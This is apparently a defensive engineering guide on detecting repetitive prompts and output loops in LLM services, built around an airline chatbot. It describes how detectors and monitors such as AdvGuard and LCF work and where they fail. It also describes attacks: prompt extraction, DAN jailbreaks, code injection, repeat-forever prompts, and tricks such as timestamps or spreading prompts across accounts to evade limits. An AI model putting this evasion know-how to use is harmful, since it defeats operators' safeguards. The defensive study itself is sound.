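An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Programs often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A simple anomaly detector stores the embeddings of many normal prompts and finds the one most similar to each new prompt. If e is the embedding of the new prompt and r ranges over the stored ones, the anomaly score is

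A = 1 − max cos(e, r)

The score's usefulness depends largely on the quality of the reference set. The airline could take several thousand questions from its logs, remove personal details and known attacks, and discard near-duplicates so that baggage questions don't dominate. It should keep unusual but legitimate messages, such as complaints, questions in other languages and pasted itineraries, because any kind of message missing from the set will look anomalous.

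*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system for catching users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions. AdvGuard starts with a varied reference set of harmless queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and a classifier evaluates the pattern of links. In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attacks and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries.

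Other systems compare prompts with known attacks instead of normal traffic. The filter by Onitiju and Vakilinia, for example, calculates each prompt's similarity to a stored set of attack prompts. This avoids flagging a customer merely because her question is unusual, but it may miss a new kind of attack that resembles nothing in the set.

Normal traffic also changes. If the airline starts to carry pets, questions about dog crates will look anomalous until somebody adds examples to the reference set. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that a strong shift in harmless prompts could weaken their detector or require recalibration, and they recommend auditing false positives by language and subject. Updating the reference set automatically would save work, but an attacker could send many strange prompts until the detector treated them as normal. It is safer to have someone review a sample of recent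 prompts before adding them to the set.

Embeddings are probably a poor way to find repetition. Many embedding models average the representations of a text's tokens, so three thousand copies of "ticket" may well produce nearly the same embedding as the single word. In an airline's system, that embedding would be close to those of ordinary questions about tickets, while the embedding of a harmless message about a sick relative could be further away. Developers can easily test this by comparing the embedding of one copy of a word with that of many copies.

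The length limits of embedding models make the problem worse. Onitiju and Vakilinia's filter uses a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as does AdvGuard (its paper names the model as one option). By default, this model processes only the first 256 tokens, so a repetitive passage further into a prompt would not affect the score. Splitting the prompt into pieces and scoring each one would avoid this but require more computation.

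AdvGuard's links between queries could be more useful than the embedding of any single prompt. If a customer spreads a run of repeated text over fifty short messages, the messages will be almost identical and AdvGuard should link them. Counting repeats in the assembled prompt would detect the same repetition with less computation, but only if the application keeps all the messages in the prompt.

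### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by training on many labelled examples, so the harmful prompts it can detect depend on the examples its developers collected.

Onitiju and Vakilinia gathered attack prompts for their filter from online forums, competitions and research papers, then wrote variations until they had 10,000. They sorted the prompts into six categories: impersonating a character, subverting the model's logic, disguising the request, claiming special privileges, manipulating the model through flattery or urgency, and extracting data. The data extraction category includes attempts to make a model reproduce its training data, but its definition describes direct requests, not long repetitive inputs.

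AdvGuard's first stage is a classifier built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and trained on attempts to extract hidden instructions. The training examples include what Nayan and colleagues call "repetition traps", which are requests that tell a language model to keep repeating something, such as a sentence that begins "Here is my system prompt". These requests can be short, so detecting them is a different task from detecting prompts that consist of repeated text.

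Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label prompts and replies according to a safety policy, is much larger. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested two versions on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. The first version caught 85% of the attacks and the second 67%. Based on their precision, they wrongly flagged about 1.1% and 0.7% of the harmless prompts. Each check took about half a second on a powerful GPU. The attacks were harmful requests with added text designed to defeat a model's refusals and, in some cases, to evade Llama Guard as well. None of the attack types consisted of repetition.

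Some toolkits include a trained model that flags nonsensical input. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used one, the "gibberish scanner" in LLM Guard (a separate product from Llama Guard). This scanner seems more likely than the others to respond to a long run of "ticket", but it may miss repeated text that makes sense, such as a licence agreement pasted ten times.

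None of these classifiers seems to have a published detection rate for long repetitive prompts. A developer who already uses one can estimate its rate by sending it a few dozen such prompts with different repeat units and lengths. The test should include prompts in which the repetition starts late, because many small classifiers process only about 512 tokens at a time.

A classifier trained specifically to detect repetition would mostly learn to estimate what simple counts measure exactly, even though a program could generate any number of training examples. A more promising use for a model is to decide whether a passage flagged by the counts is harmless. *LZ Penalty* (2025) does something similar with model outputs. It combines a search for strings that occur at least 20 times with a judgement from GPT-4o, which is instructed to ignore text that is "merely repetitive" and report only loops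 that look like a malfunction.

The second model could classify repetition in a prompt as a likely fare table, conversion error or attempt to disturb the system. But if it processes three thousand copies of "ticket", it may fail in the same way as the model it protects. The program can reduce this risk by sending the second model only a short excerpt and the number of repeats.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

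Perplexity filters, embeddings and classifiers all analyze the prompt's text. A monitor can instead measure the prompt's effect on the model by using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes one such monitor, LCF. LCF relies on the observation that a normal prompt changes the model's hidden states smoothly from layer to layer, while a hostile one often causes abrupt changes.

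LCF uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For each layer l, it calculates the difference δₗ between that layer's hidden state and the next layer's. Developers first record these differences for 200 normal prompts, along with the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of every number in them. The score of a new prompt at layer l is

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) ÷ σₗ‖

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to numbers that hardly vary in normal use. LCF then standardises each layer's score, again using the 200 prompts, and combines the results into a single distance:

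D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z contains the standardised scores of all layers, z̄ is their normal average, and the matrix P accounts for layers whose scores usually rise and fall together. Several small, unusual deviations can therefore give a prompt a high D even if no single layer stands out.

Min and colleagues set the threshold using the same 200 prompts. They score each prompt after recalculating the combination step without it, because a prompt that helped define what is normal would look more normal than it should. They then choose a threshold that 10% of these scores exceed. LCF blocks any new prompt that scores above the threshold before the model produces its first token.

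The researchers tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Depending on the model, it detected 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character called DAN, 62% to 100% of milder role-play jailbreaks, and 66% to 99% of prompts with gibberish added by an automated search. In the jailbreak tests, LCF also flagged 13% to 22% of normal prompts.

To test LCF on prompt injection, the team took 100 e-mail tasks and 100 programming questions for each model and inserted either a plain-language instruction or malicious code. LCF detected every plain-language instruction in both settings and all the code in e-mails, but it missed some of the code in programming questions.

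| Model | Code injected into e-mail | Code injected into programming questions | Harmless programming questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 43% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 88% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 19% |

In one example that Llama-3 missed, the programming question scored 4.24 on its own and 3.65 after the researchers added the malicious code, both below the threshold of 5.57. The injected code made the prompt look more normal, presumably because the normal prompts in that setting also contained code. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model avoided such errors because its representations better distinguish malicious code from normal code.

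This weakness matters for repetition because a service that handles tables, logs and forms normally receives plenty of repetitive text. If the 200 calibration prompts include such documents, a harmful run of tokens may not stand out from them. If the prompts don't include them, LCF may flag every large table. A general set of prompts can't replace examples from the service itself, since Min and colleagues found that calibration on ordinary instructions did not carry over to e-mail or programming questions.

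LCF's false positive rates are too high for it to block prompts on its own in most services. At the rates measured for prompt injection, an airline that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day would wrongly block between 1,300 and 1,900 of them. A stricter threshold for flagging prompts would block fewer harmless questions but miss more attacks. LCF is very fast, though, and slowed the two models on which the team measured its speed by less than 0.1%.

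None of the tests involved repetitive input. The restriction to the last token is a particular concern because the Dropbox experiments put a question after the repeated tokens, and the question's final token might look fairly normal even if thousands of earlier ones didn't. The tests with attackers who knew about LCF covered only backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, and not prompts written to evade it. Under the strongest pressure to avoid detection, one of three types of backdoor got past LCF in 76.5% of cases.

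### Hidden states as a repetition signal

A model's internal scores have already helped to detect repetition in its output. *Nougat* (2023) describes a model that converts images of academic documents to text and sometimes gets stuck repeating one sentence. Searching for exact repeats was not enough because the model might alternate between two sentences and change a few words. The developers therefore track the score of the most likely token at each step and check the last 200 tokens while the model is still generating text.

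For prompts, the hidden states in the early layers may provide a more direct signal. In several open models, when one token repeats many times in a row, copies of it develop the very large hidden states that normally only the first token has. An operator could measure the size of the hidden state at every position after one of the early layers and count how many are close to the first token's. An ordinary prompt should have one or a few, while a prompt with a long run of one token might have hundreds. This method is inferred from experiments that explain the effect, and it has no published error rates.

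The approach could catch runs of similar tokens that disturb the model without repeating exactly, which n-gram counts miss. It could also save computing time. If the signal appeared by the fourth of 32 layers, the operator could stop processing the prompt and skip the remaining 28. LCF can't prevent the delays that repetitive prompts cause, because it has to wait until the whole prompt has passed through every layer.

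A check for large hidden states would miss some inputs. Some words create no large hidden states in LLaMA-2, and repeated two-token phrases may not either. Models whose developers have suppressed attention sinks might give no signal. An operator would have to test each model separately and keep the simple counts for everything else.

### Access, delay and added value

The table compares the four methods with the simple counts, which need only the text and a tokenizer and usually take a few milliseconds.

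| Method | Access needed | Added delay | What it adds to the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities from some language model | One pass through a second model, or almost none if the operator uses the main model | Near-repeats in which words or numbers vary |
| Embedding distance | The text and a sample of normal prompts | One pass through a small model; 33 milliseconds on average for all of AdvGuard | Off-topic prompts and series of similar messages |
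| Trained classifier | The text and, for training, labelled examples | About half a second for Llama Guard; usually less for small classifiers | Hostile instructions |
| Activation monitor | The main model's hidden states | Under 0.1% for LCF | Possibly, inputs that disturb the model without exact repeats |

A company that rents its model can't use an activation monitor. For the airline, simple counts would catch most repetition, and a perplexity check with a small second model would be the most sensible addition if its logs contain many near-repeats. A trained classifier or an embedding detector may be worthwhile for other attacks, but the airline shouldn't rely on either to find repetition.

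Measuring the model's early hidden states seems the most promising of an operator's additional options, because it would show directly whether a prompt has begun to disturb the model. But someone first has to establish how often harmless prompts produce the same signal.

To limit delays, some developers use a fast detector to decide which prompts a slow one should check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to select prompts for Llama Guard. This reduced the number of prompts Llama Guard had to process by 42% for the first version and 34% for the second, with about the same overall accuracy. However, the arrangement could miss repetitive prompts. If a run of "ticket" lowers the model's uncertainty, it would not trigger the entropy detector, so Llama Guard would never check the prompt. Running the simple counts on every prompt first would catch these cases with very little extra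 computation.

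## Setting thresholds and responding to a flagged prompt

Developers who score prompts for repetition have to decide which scores to flag and how to handle the flagged prompts. Both decisions depend on the application's ordinary traffic, because plenty of harmless text is as repetitive as an attack.

### Harmless text that repeats

Ordinary text can be highly repetitive. A payment log may contain the same error line 400 times, and the export of an empty spreadsheet can be pages of zeros and commas. Generated source code often includes long arrays of identical values, and plain-text reports use rows of dashes as separators. The lyrics of Daft Punk's "Around the World" are the title repeated 144 times, which would exceed the limit of 32 consecutive copies that OLMo's developers set for training data.

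DNA is an extreme case. Human chromosomes end in the sequence TTAGGG, repeated hundreds or thousands of times in a row, and no limit on the number of copies can distinguish these repeats from an attack. Rules about specialist formats are also easy to get wrong. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening biological sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a harmless sequence because it treated the letters B and Z, which are standard codes for an ambiguous position, as errors.

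Faulty software produces much of the rest. In *openAI API Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users whose prompts were refused as repetitive mention scraped web pages, documents full of blank space, and transcripts from Whisper. Whisper, a speech recognition model, can repeat the same letters many times when a recording is weak. LlamaIndex, a company that converts scanned documents to text with AI models, traced some of its outages to loops of blank space and repeated text. If such a loop is saved in a document, it enters the prompt whenever the system retrieves that document to answer a question.

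Defining a false positive by the prompt's effect is more useful than defining it by the sender's intent, because accidental repetition can also disturb a model. A team can send a flagged prompt to the model several times with the repeats and several times without them, then compare the answers. If the repeats make no difference, the flag was probably a false alarm, at least for lost instructions.

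### A cut-off for each field

The airline could start by running its check for about four weeks without acting on the results. Four weeks include weekends and a month-end, when unusual reports tend to arrive. For each piece of text, the program records the scores, the field or document type, the language and the length. Someone then removes the harmful prompts from the sample, and the remaining scores show what is normal.

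Suppose the airline accepts false alarms on 0.1% of customer questions and has a sample of 20,000 harmless ones. The cut-off then lies between the 20th and 21st most repetitive questions, which might be 12 consecutive copies of a phrase. The same calculation for error logs might give 900. If both used the same limit, 12 would flag many of the logs, and 900 would let customers send runs several times as long as those that made GPT-3.5 skip a question.

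False positive rates of filters for other kinds of harmful text also vary this much between document types. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt injection detectors on harmless texts from four fields. At the same threshold, a simple word-based detector flagged 25% of the legal texts, about 1% of the financial ones and none of the medical ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons had false positive rates of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set.

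The application should determine the document type from the text's source. If it relies on the text's appearance, an attacker can put a timestamp above a run of "ticket" to get the higher limit for logs. An attacker can also get that limit through an upload form that accepts real logs, so a field with a high limit needs other protection, such as using a model without tools.

A small sample of harmless prompts cannot confirm that a check meets a strict false positive target. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of attacks on single-purpose agents, calibrated its thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1% on 100 harmless queries. As a rule of thumb, if a check flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts, its true false positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 100 prompts, that limit is 3%, which is still above the 1% target. Demonstrating a rate below 0.01% takes about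 30,000 prompts with no flags.

The prompts used to test a threshold must be different from the ones used to choose it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors, set a threshold on the same harmless texts it used for testing. According to the paper, this favours the detectors, because a deployed system's threshold has to be set in advance.

Some measures also need cut-offs that vary with prompt length. Huang and colleagues, who measured how repetition slows mixture-of-experts models, also used Llama-3-8B to calculate the perplexity of three kinds of prompt.

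| Length in tokens | Ordinary chat text | Code | Repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.4 | 11.8 | 1.98 |
| 512 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 1.10 |
| 2,048 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 8,192 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 1.21 |

They conclude that a limit strict enough to catch repetition would also reject legitimate code. But in their figures, the lowest value for code is almost twice the highest for a repeated token, so a limit could fall between the two. However, one figure per category does not show how much individual files vary. The code also consisted of patches written for real projects, and generated code would probably score lower. The airline can find out whether such a limit would work only by scoring its own files.

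Teams usually respond to false alarms by adding exceptions, which tend to outlive their purpose. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined public collections of rules for detecting computer intrusions. One rule had excluded the whole "Program Files" folder for three and a half years, despite a comment asking users to replace the exclusion with the specific applications they knew to be safe. Each exception, such as one for a supplier's fare tables, should have a named owner and an expiry date.

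### Ten harmful prompts in a million

Even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives N = 1,000,000 requests a day, of which h = 10 are harmful. If its check detects a share d of the harmful prompts and has a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = h·d ÷ (h·d + (N − h)·f)

With 95% detection and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the check catches 9.5 harmful prompts a day on average and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.19%. The table shows the results for other rates, assuming a person takes two minutes to review each flag.

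| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 1,667 hours |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.19% | 167 hours |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% | 4 hours |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, even catching all ten harmful prompts would raise precision only from 0.19% to 0.20%.

The figure of ten is an assumption, and the true number may change from day to day. During an attack with 1,000 harmful prompts, the check with a 0.5% false positive rate would have a precision of 16%. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of a harmful prompt during a burst of similar flags, which can justify a stricter response until the burst ends.

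The best published rates for a deployed filter come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of the company's weapons filters on real traffic for a month without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or about 500 in a million, whereas the 2025 version had a refusal rate of 0.38%. These figures include any genuine attacks, so the false positive rates should be slightly lower.

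Filters tested only in the laboratory usually do worse. Onitiju and Vakilinia describe their filter as production-ready, but its false positive rate of 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in this example. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. If harmless prompts outnumbered attacks by 999 to 1, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. It also flagged 31% of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and prompt design. Most of these false positives scored close to the maximum, so a higher threshold would have removed few of them. A higher threshold would not clear a long DNA repeat either, because it scores as high as any attack.

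No one seems to have published a comparable rate for a deployed repetition filter. Simple counts may do better than these classifiers on customer questions, which rarely contain much repetition, and worse on logs and tables.

A check with low precision can still be worthwhile. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it raises about 526 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches, so it is worth using if catching that prompt prevents more harm than the false alarms cause. This is unlikely if each false alarm means refusing a customer, but quite possible if it only means shortening a row of dashes.

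### Different cut-offs for different harms

To guard against lost instructions and leaked training text, the team should count the consecutive copies of repeated text in each prompt and set the cut-off well below the number that disrupts its own model. If harmless documents exceed that cut-off, the team has to choose a response that the users who submit them can tolerate.

A limit of 300 consecutive copies, chosen to prevent divergence, would do almost nothing to prevent the routing slowdown. Repeated tokens go to the same experts even in short prompts, so an attacker could send many prompts with 250 copies each. Without triggering a flag, about 65 of these prompts would fill a batch of 16,384 tokens, the size that Huang and colleagues used.

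To limit the slowdown, an operator has to count repeated tokens over time. The program could total the tokens in each account's repetitive passages and throttle any account that exceeds, say, 20,000 a minute. A company that rents its model can leave the routing problem to the provider, but it still pays for the tokens.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

The program can respond to a flag in six main ways, with different consequences for a customer who has done nothing wrong.

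| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Loses the whole request and may not know why | None, because the model never receives the text |
| Shorten | Loses whatever the program cuts | Can remove the question or the end of a document |
| Collapse the repeats | Usually little | Can lose counts, positions and small differences |
| Ask the user | One extra step, or a stalled job if nobody is there to answer | None unless the user agrees to a change |
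| Process with tighter limits and no tools | A shorter answer and no actions such as booking changes | None, but the model may still lose its instructions |
| Log only | None that the user notices, apart from the loss of privacy | None, and no protection either |

Shire and Kim point out that a filter's refusal is final in a way that a model's own refusal is not, because the filter blocks an odd request before the model can interpret it. The customer may also be unable to find the cause. Yadav, in *Server responded with a status 424 in Azure Open AI*, describes an application that rejected "Medical insurance policy" as repetitive but accepted "Do we offer any medical insurance policy". The application added company documents to each question, so the repetition was probably in those documents, which the user could not see or change.

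Refusals can also block the rest of a conversation. The forum post *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History* gives the example of a user who asks a model to write "hello" 200 times. The reply stays in the history sent with each later message, so the filter rejects all of them. An application can avoid this by removing the flagged passage from the history.

Shortening a prompt is risky because the simplest method, cutting off the end, can remove the user's question. In the airline's example, the question about bags comes after three thousand copies of "ticket", so it would be cut first. The program should cut inside the repetitive passage, which its counters have already located.

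Collapsing keeps a few copies and replaces the others with a note. This function does so for identical lines:

```python
from itertools import groupby

def collapse_lines(text, keep=3):
    out = []
    for line, group in groupby(text.splitlines()):
        n = len(list(group))
        out += [line] * min(n, keep)
        if n > keep:
            out.append(f"[line repeated {n - keep} more times]")
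    return "\n".join(out)
```

If the program collapses repeated lines and adds a note giving the count, a log with 400 identical errors shrinks to four lines, and the model can still report how often the error occurred. Without the note, the model could misread text in which the number of repeats matters. In the gene behind Huntington's disease, for example, 20 consecutive copies of CAG are normal and 40 cause the disease. Collapsing also damages tables, because the model can't answer a question about row 47 if that row is gone. Copies that differ only in a time or a price should stay as they are unless the user agrees to lose the differences. A customer could also type a false note, so the program should delete any notes already in the text before adding its own.

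Asking the user works well in a live chat. The airline's program could reply that the message repeats "ticket" 3,000 times and offer to send it with only one copy of the word. An attacker would learn something about the limit from this reply, and Nayan and colleagues assume in their tests that attackers learn from denial messages. But a vague message would mainly inconvenience honest customers, because anyone can find a limit on repetition with a dozen trial prompts. If the user chooses to send the original, the program should still apply its other restrictions.

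Tighter limits suit prompts that the program can't safely rewrite, such as DNA or code. The application can send them to a model without tools, cap the length of the reply, and use a separate queue so that they don't delay other customers. Similarly, OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, says that requests flagged as suspicious cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post by the developer Daniel Vaughan, reports that ordinary programming work often triggers the switch.

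A flag can also lead to a second, more careful check. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier, and the two stages together flagged 0.05%. The first stage could have a false positive rate that would be unacceptable for refusals, because each false positive only used some extra computing time. A repetition counter could serve as a first stage in the same way.

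For most applications, the best default is to collapse repeated tool results and identical log lines, and to ask when a customer's question is flagged. Refusal makes sense for prompts too long to process safely and for accounts that are obviously attacking the system. The team also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to block those actions whenever review is unavailable. A chatbot that only answers questions could reasonably let the prompt through, as long as its length cap still works.

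### Patterns across requests

Some problems are visible only across many requests. An attacker can send hundreds of prompts that each stay below every single-prompt limit, and a faulty export job may produce the same pattern by accident.

It is better to group flagged prompts by their repeat unit, which stays the same whatever comes first and however many copies follow, than by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole text. Changing one word changes the hash, and attackers have a reason to do this. Huang and colleagues note that altering the first token prevents a service from reusing stored computation for a prompt it has already processed. A repeated two-token phrase can be read as starting with either token, so the program should always store the version that comes first alphabetically.

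The airline could use embeddings to detect similar prompts that have no common repeat unit, as Nayan and colleagues do in AdvGuard. Harmless conversations also contain many similar messages, because people rephrase questions and ask for corrections. AdvGuard flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless conversational traffic. It keeps only a limited window of history for each session and is not designed to detect attackers who spread their prompts over several accounts. Counting repeated tokens across the whole service would catch some of those attacks, since the slowdown depends on the total and not on who sent the prompts.

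Counting flags per account can penalize heavy users for false alarms. An account that sends 1,000 harmless prompts a day can expect five false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the alarms are independent, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags in a day would suspend this one on about 87% of days. The share of an account's prompts that raise a flag is a fairer measure, but a customer with one faulty scanner could still have a very high share. Vaughan reports that repeated flags in OpenAI's cybersecurity system can cause all of an account's requests to be rerouted. Someone should look at a few of the prompts before imposing such a broad measure.

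False alarms also accumulate within a single task. If the check wrongly flags 0.5% of tool results and an agent reads 20 of them per task, about 9.5% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. The team should therefore measure the share of interrupted tasks as well as the share of flagged texts, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does for one of its test sets.

### Logs and privacy

For each flag, the airline should record the time, the field, all the scores, the cut-off, the length of the repeat unit, the number of copies and the response. It should also record the versions of the model, the tokenizer and the check, because a score is hard to interpret without them. The airline should note whether the customer tried again or gave up, since this may be the only sign that a refusal was a mistake. The team should also review a random sample of unflagged prompts to find out what the check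 misses.

Most of the information in the log can be recorded without storing any text from the prompt. A full prompt may contain a passport number or a medical complaint, and even a repeat unit can be personal, for example if a faulty form repeats a passenger's name 400 times. The program can store a hash of the unit instead. An ordinary hash is not enough, because anyone with the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Adding a key to the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

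Reviewers will occasionally need to see the text of flagged prompts. The airline can keep short excerpts from a sample of them, restrict who may read the excerpts, and delete them after perhaps 30 days. Customers should be able to find out that the airline does this.

### When the model or the traffic changes

A threshold measured in tokens is valid only for the tokenizer it was set for. A row of eighty dashes may be two tokens in one model and eighty in another, so the same document can pass before a model upgrade and fail after it. The new model may also tolerate more or fewer repeats.

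Before each change of model, the team should rescore a set of harmless documents, choose new cut-offs, and test again how many copies disturb the model. The set has to contain actual text, because a log of old scores can't be converted to a new tokenizer. The team should not keep customers' prompts for this purpose, so it needs documents that it wrote itself or has permission to keep. It can then run the old and new checks side by side for a week, acting only on the old check's results.

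Calibrating a threshold on public data only approximates how much real traffic it will flag. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Thresholds for trained classifiers need particular care because retraining can change the scale of the scores. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting values, the threshold that worked best ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

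*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that a model and its classifiers may both need retraining when traffic changes, even if the model has stayed the same. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic alarm for such changes on four classifiers. The alarm detected 91.5% of the changes and went off in 5.6% of the streams where nothing had changed. A team with a few simple counters may need only a weekly chart of the share of texts flagged in each field. If the share doubles, someone should read a sample before moving the cut-off, because the cause could be an attack, a new type of document or a broken export.

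A company that rents its model should also track the provider's refusals. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026), a status page notice, records an incident of about 85 minutes on 29 July 2026. The notice gives no cause, but OpenAI has used the same code to refuse repetitive prompts, so a developer who saw only the errors might have spent the incident looking for repetition in customers' messages.

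## Watching the output and the service

A prompt that contains no repetition can still make a model repeat itself endlessly. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to repeat the phrase "poem secret" forever. Their request had only eight tokens, six for the instruction and two for the phrase, so a repetition counter would not have flagged it. The model, a version with a 32,000-token context window, wrote more than 10,700 tokens before the connection closed after ten minutes. At about 18 tokens a second, filling the window would have taken half an hour.

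The phrase may have helped, because a related OpenAI model repeated words of two or three tokens for much longer than it repeated single tokens. Breitenbach and Wood note that short prompts that produce such long replies are hard to find. But an attacker who has found one can send it many times.

Blocking the words "repeat forever" would not help much, since a request to list every number up to a million could have the same effect. The application also has to watch what the model writes and how much computing it uses.

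### Caps on length and time

The simplest control is a cap on output tokens, which most providers accept as a setting with each request. The airline set aside 1,000 tokens of its context window for the reply, and it can use the same number as its cap. That limit would have stopped the "poem secret" reply after about 56 seconds. Breitenbach and Wood recommend such a cap, and OpenAI later suggested lowering it in the error message for overlong requests.

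A developer can set a separate cap for each task, based on the lengths of ordinary replies. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a higher cap, because the reasoning usually counts towards it. The application should also check why each reply ended and tell the customer if the cap cut off a long but sensible answer.

A cap on output length limits the damage from a loop but doesn't detect it, so every loop still runs to the limit. The cap does even less against leaks, because most of the longest memorised passage in the extraction experiment, which had just over 4,000 characters, would fit into 1,000 tokens.

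A time limit covers requests that produce tokens slowly or not at all, for instance because they are queued behind an overloaded batch. It saves computing time only if it also stops the model. In the Dropbox test, the ten-minute limit was set on a proxy, a server that passes requests on, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 kept running after the proxy timed out. OpenAI later added a timeout on its own servers. An application that stops waiting should cancel the request and should not retry automatically, because three retries could turn one runaway reply into four.

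Time limits also cut off harmless replies when the service is busy and the same answer takes twice as long. The token cap should therefore be the main control, with a generous time limit as a backup.

### Stopping a loop early

Models also get stuck in loops when nobody has asked for repetition. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues document one case in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (2025), in which the widely used coding tool Cursor was running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent. They describe such incidents as uncommon in leading services. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), loops became less severe as chatbots improved, but severe ones returned with models that reason at length, whose training examples often backtrack and reconsider.

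The match counter for prompts also works on a reply as it grows, if the program updates the count for every lag with each new token:

```python
def watch(stream, max_lag=400, copies=8, min_matches=200):
    tokens, streak = [], [0] * (max_lag + 1)
    for t in stream:
        for k in range(1, min(max_lag, len(tokens)) + 1):
            streak[k] = streak[k] + 1 if tokens[-k] == t else 0
            if streak[k] >= max((copies - 1) * k, min_matches):
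                return "loop", k
        tokens.append(t)
    return "finished", None
```

With these settings, the program would stop "poem secret" after 202 tokens, or about 11 seconds. It would stop a 60-token paragraph only after the paragraph had appeared eight times in a row.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly several kinds of detector respond. They had three open models write ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. A language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data. The researchers then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of normal replies in a separate sample. The table shows the median number of tokens between the start of a loop and the first alarm. A negative number means the alarm came before the loop.

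| Detector | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 3,276 | 2,958 | 3,688 |
| Share of recent text that repeats earlier text | 148 | 231 | 192 |
| Model's confidence in recent tokens | 400 | 945 | 347 |
| Probe on hidden states | −172 | −137 | 108 |

The repetition measure caught 93% to 100% of the loops and would have avoided most of the waste. In two of the models, the probe, a simple formula trained on the model's hidden states, often gave a warning before the loop began. It was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where it gave early warning of only 20% of the loops it caught in Llama and 12% in Mistral. Most applications don't need early warning, since 200 wasted tokens cost very little.

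False alarms are a bigger problem. A service can't cut off 5% of its normal replies, so it needs a stricter threshold, which will usually delay detection. Users also want some repetition, such as a song's chorus or a table with many identical cells. De Negri and colleagues counted requested repetition as normal, but did not test whether their probes can distinguish it from a malfunction.

When the program finds a loop, it can delete all but the first copy of the repeated text and return the shortened reply. It can also go back to where the loop began and have the model try again. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested this second approach by replacing only the first two tokens of a loop with other likely ones and regenerating the rest, and reports that this can often disrupt the loop.

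### Loops that vary

Some loops never repeat exactly. *Nougat*, a document-reading model from 2023, got stuck in loops on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on unfamiliar kinds of document. It changed a few words between copies and, in lists of references, sometimes numbered the repetitions, so that no two were identical.

Nougat's detector therefore relies on ℓᵢ, the score of the likeliest token at position i before its conversion to a probability. In ordinary text this score fluctuates irregularly, because some words are much easier to predict than others. In a loop the fluctuations become regular, even if a few words change. The developers measured this with a variance of variances:

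V(x) = variance of ℓ over a window of 15 tokens starting at x

E(x) = variance of V from x to the end of the text

If E falls below 6.75 and stays there, the program classifies the text as a loop. While a reply is still being generated, it has no end to measure to, so the program uses the last 200 tokens and half the threshold.

The paper gives no error rates for this detector, and the threshold depends on the scale of one model's scores. A company that rents its model may not receive those scores. To catch loops that count upwards, it could instead mask the digits before counting matches, as with log lines in a prompt.

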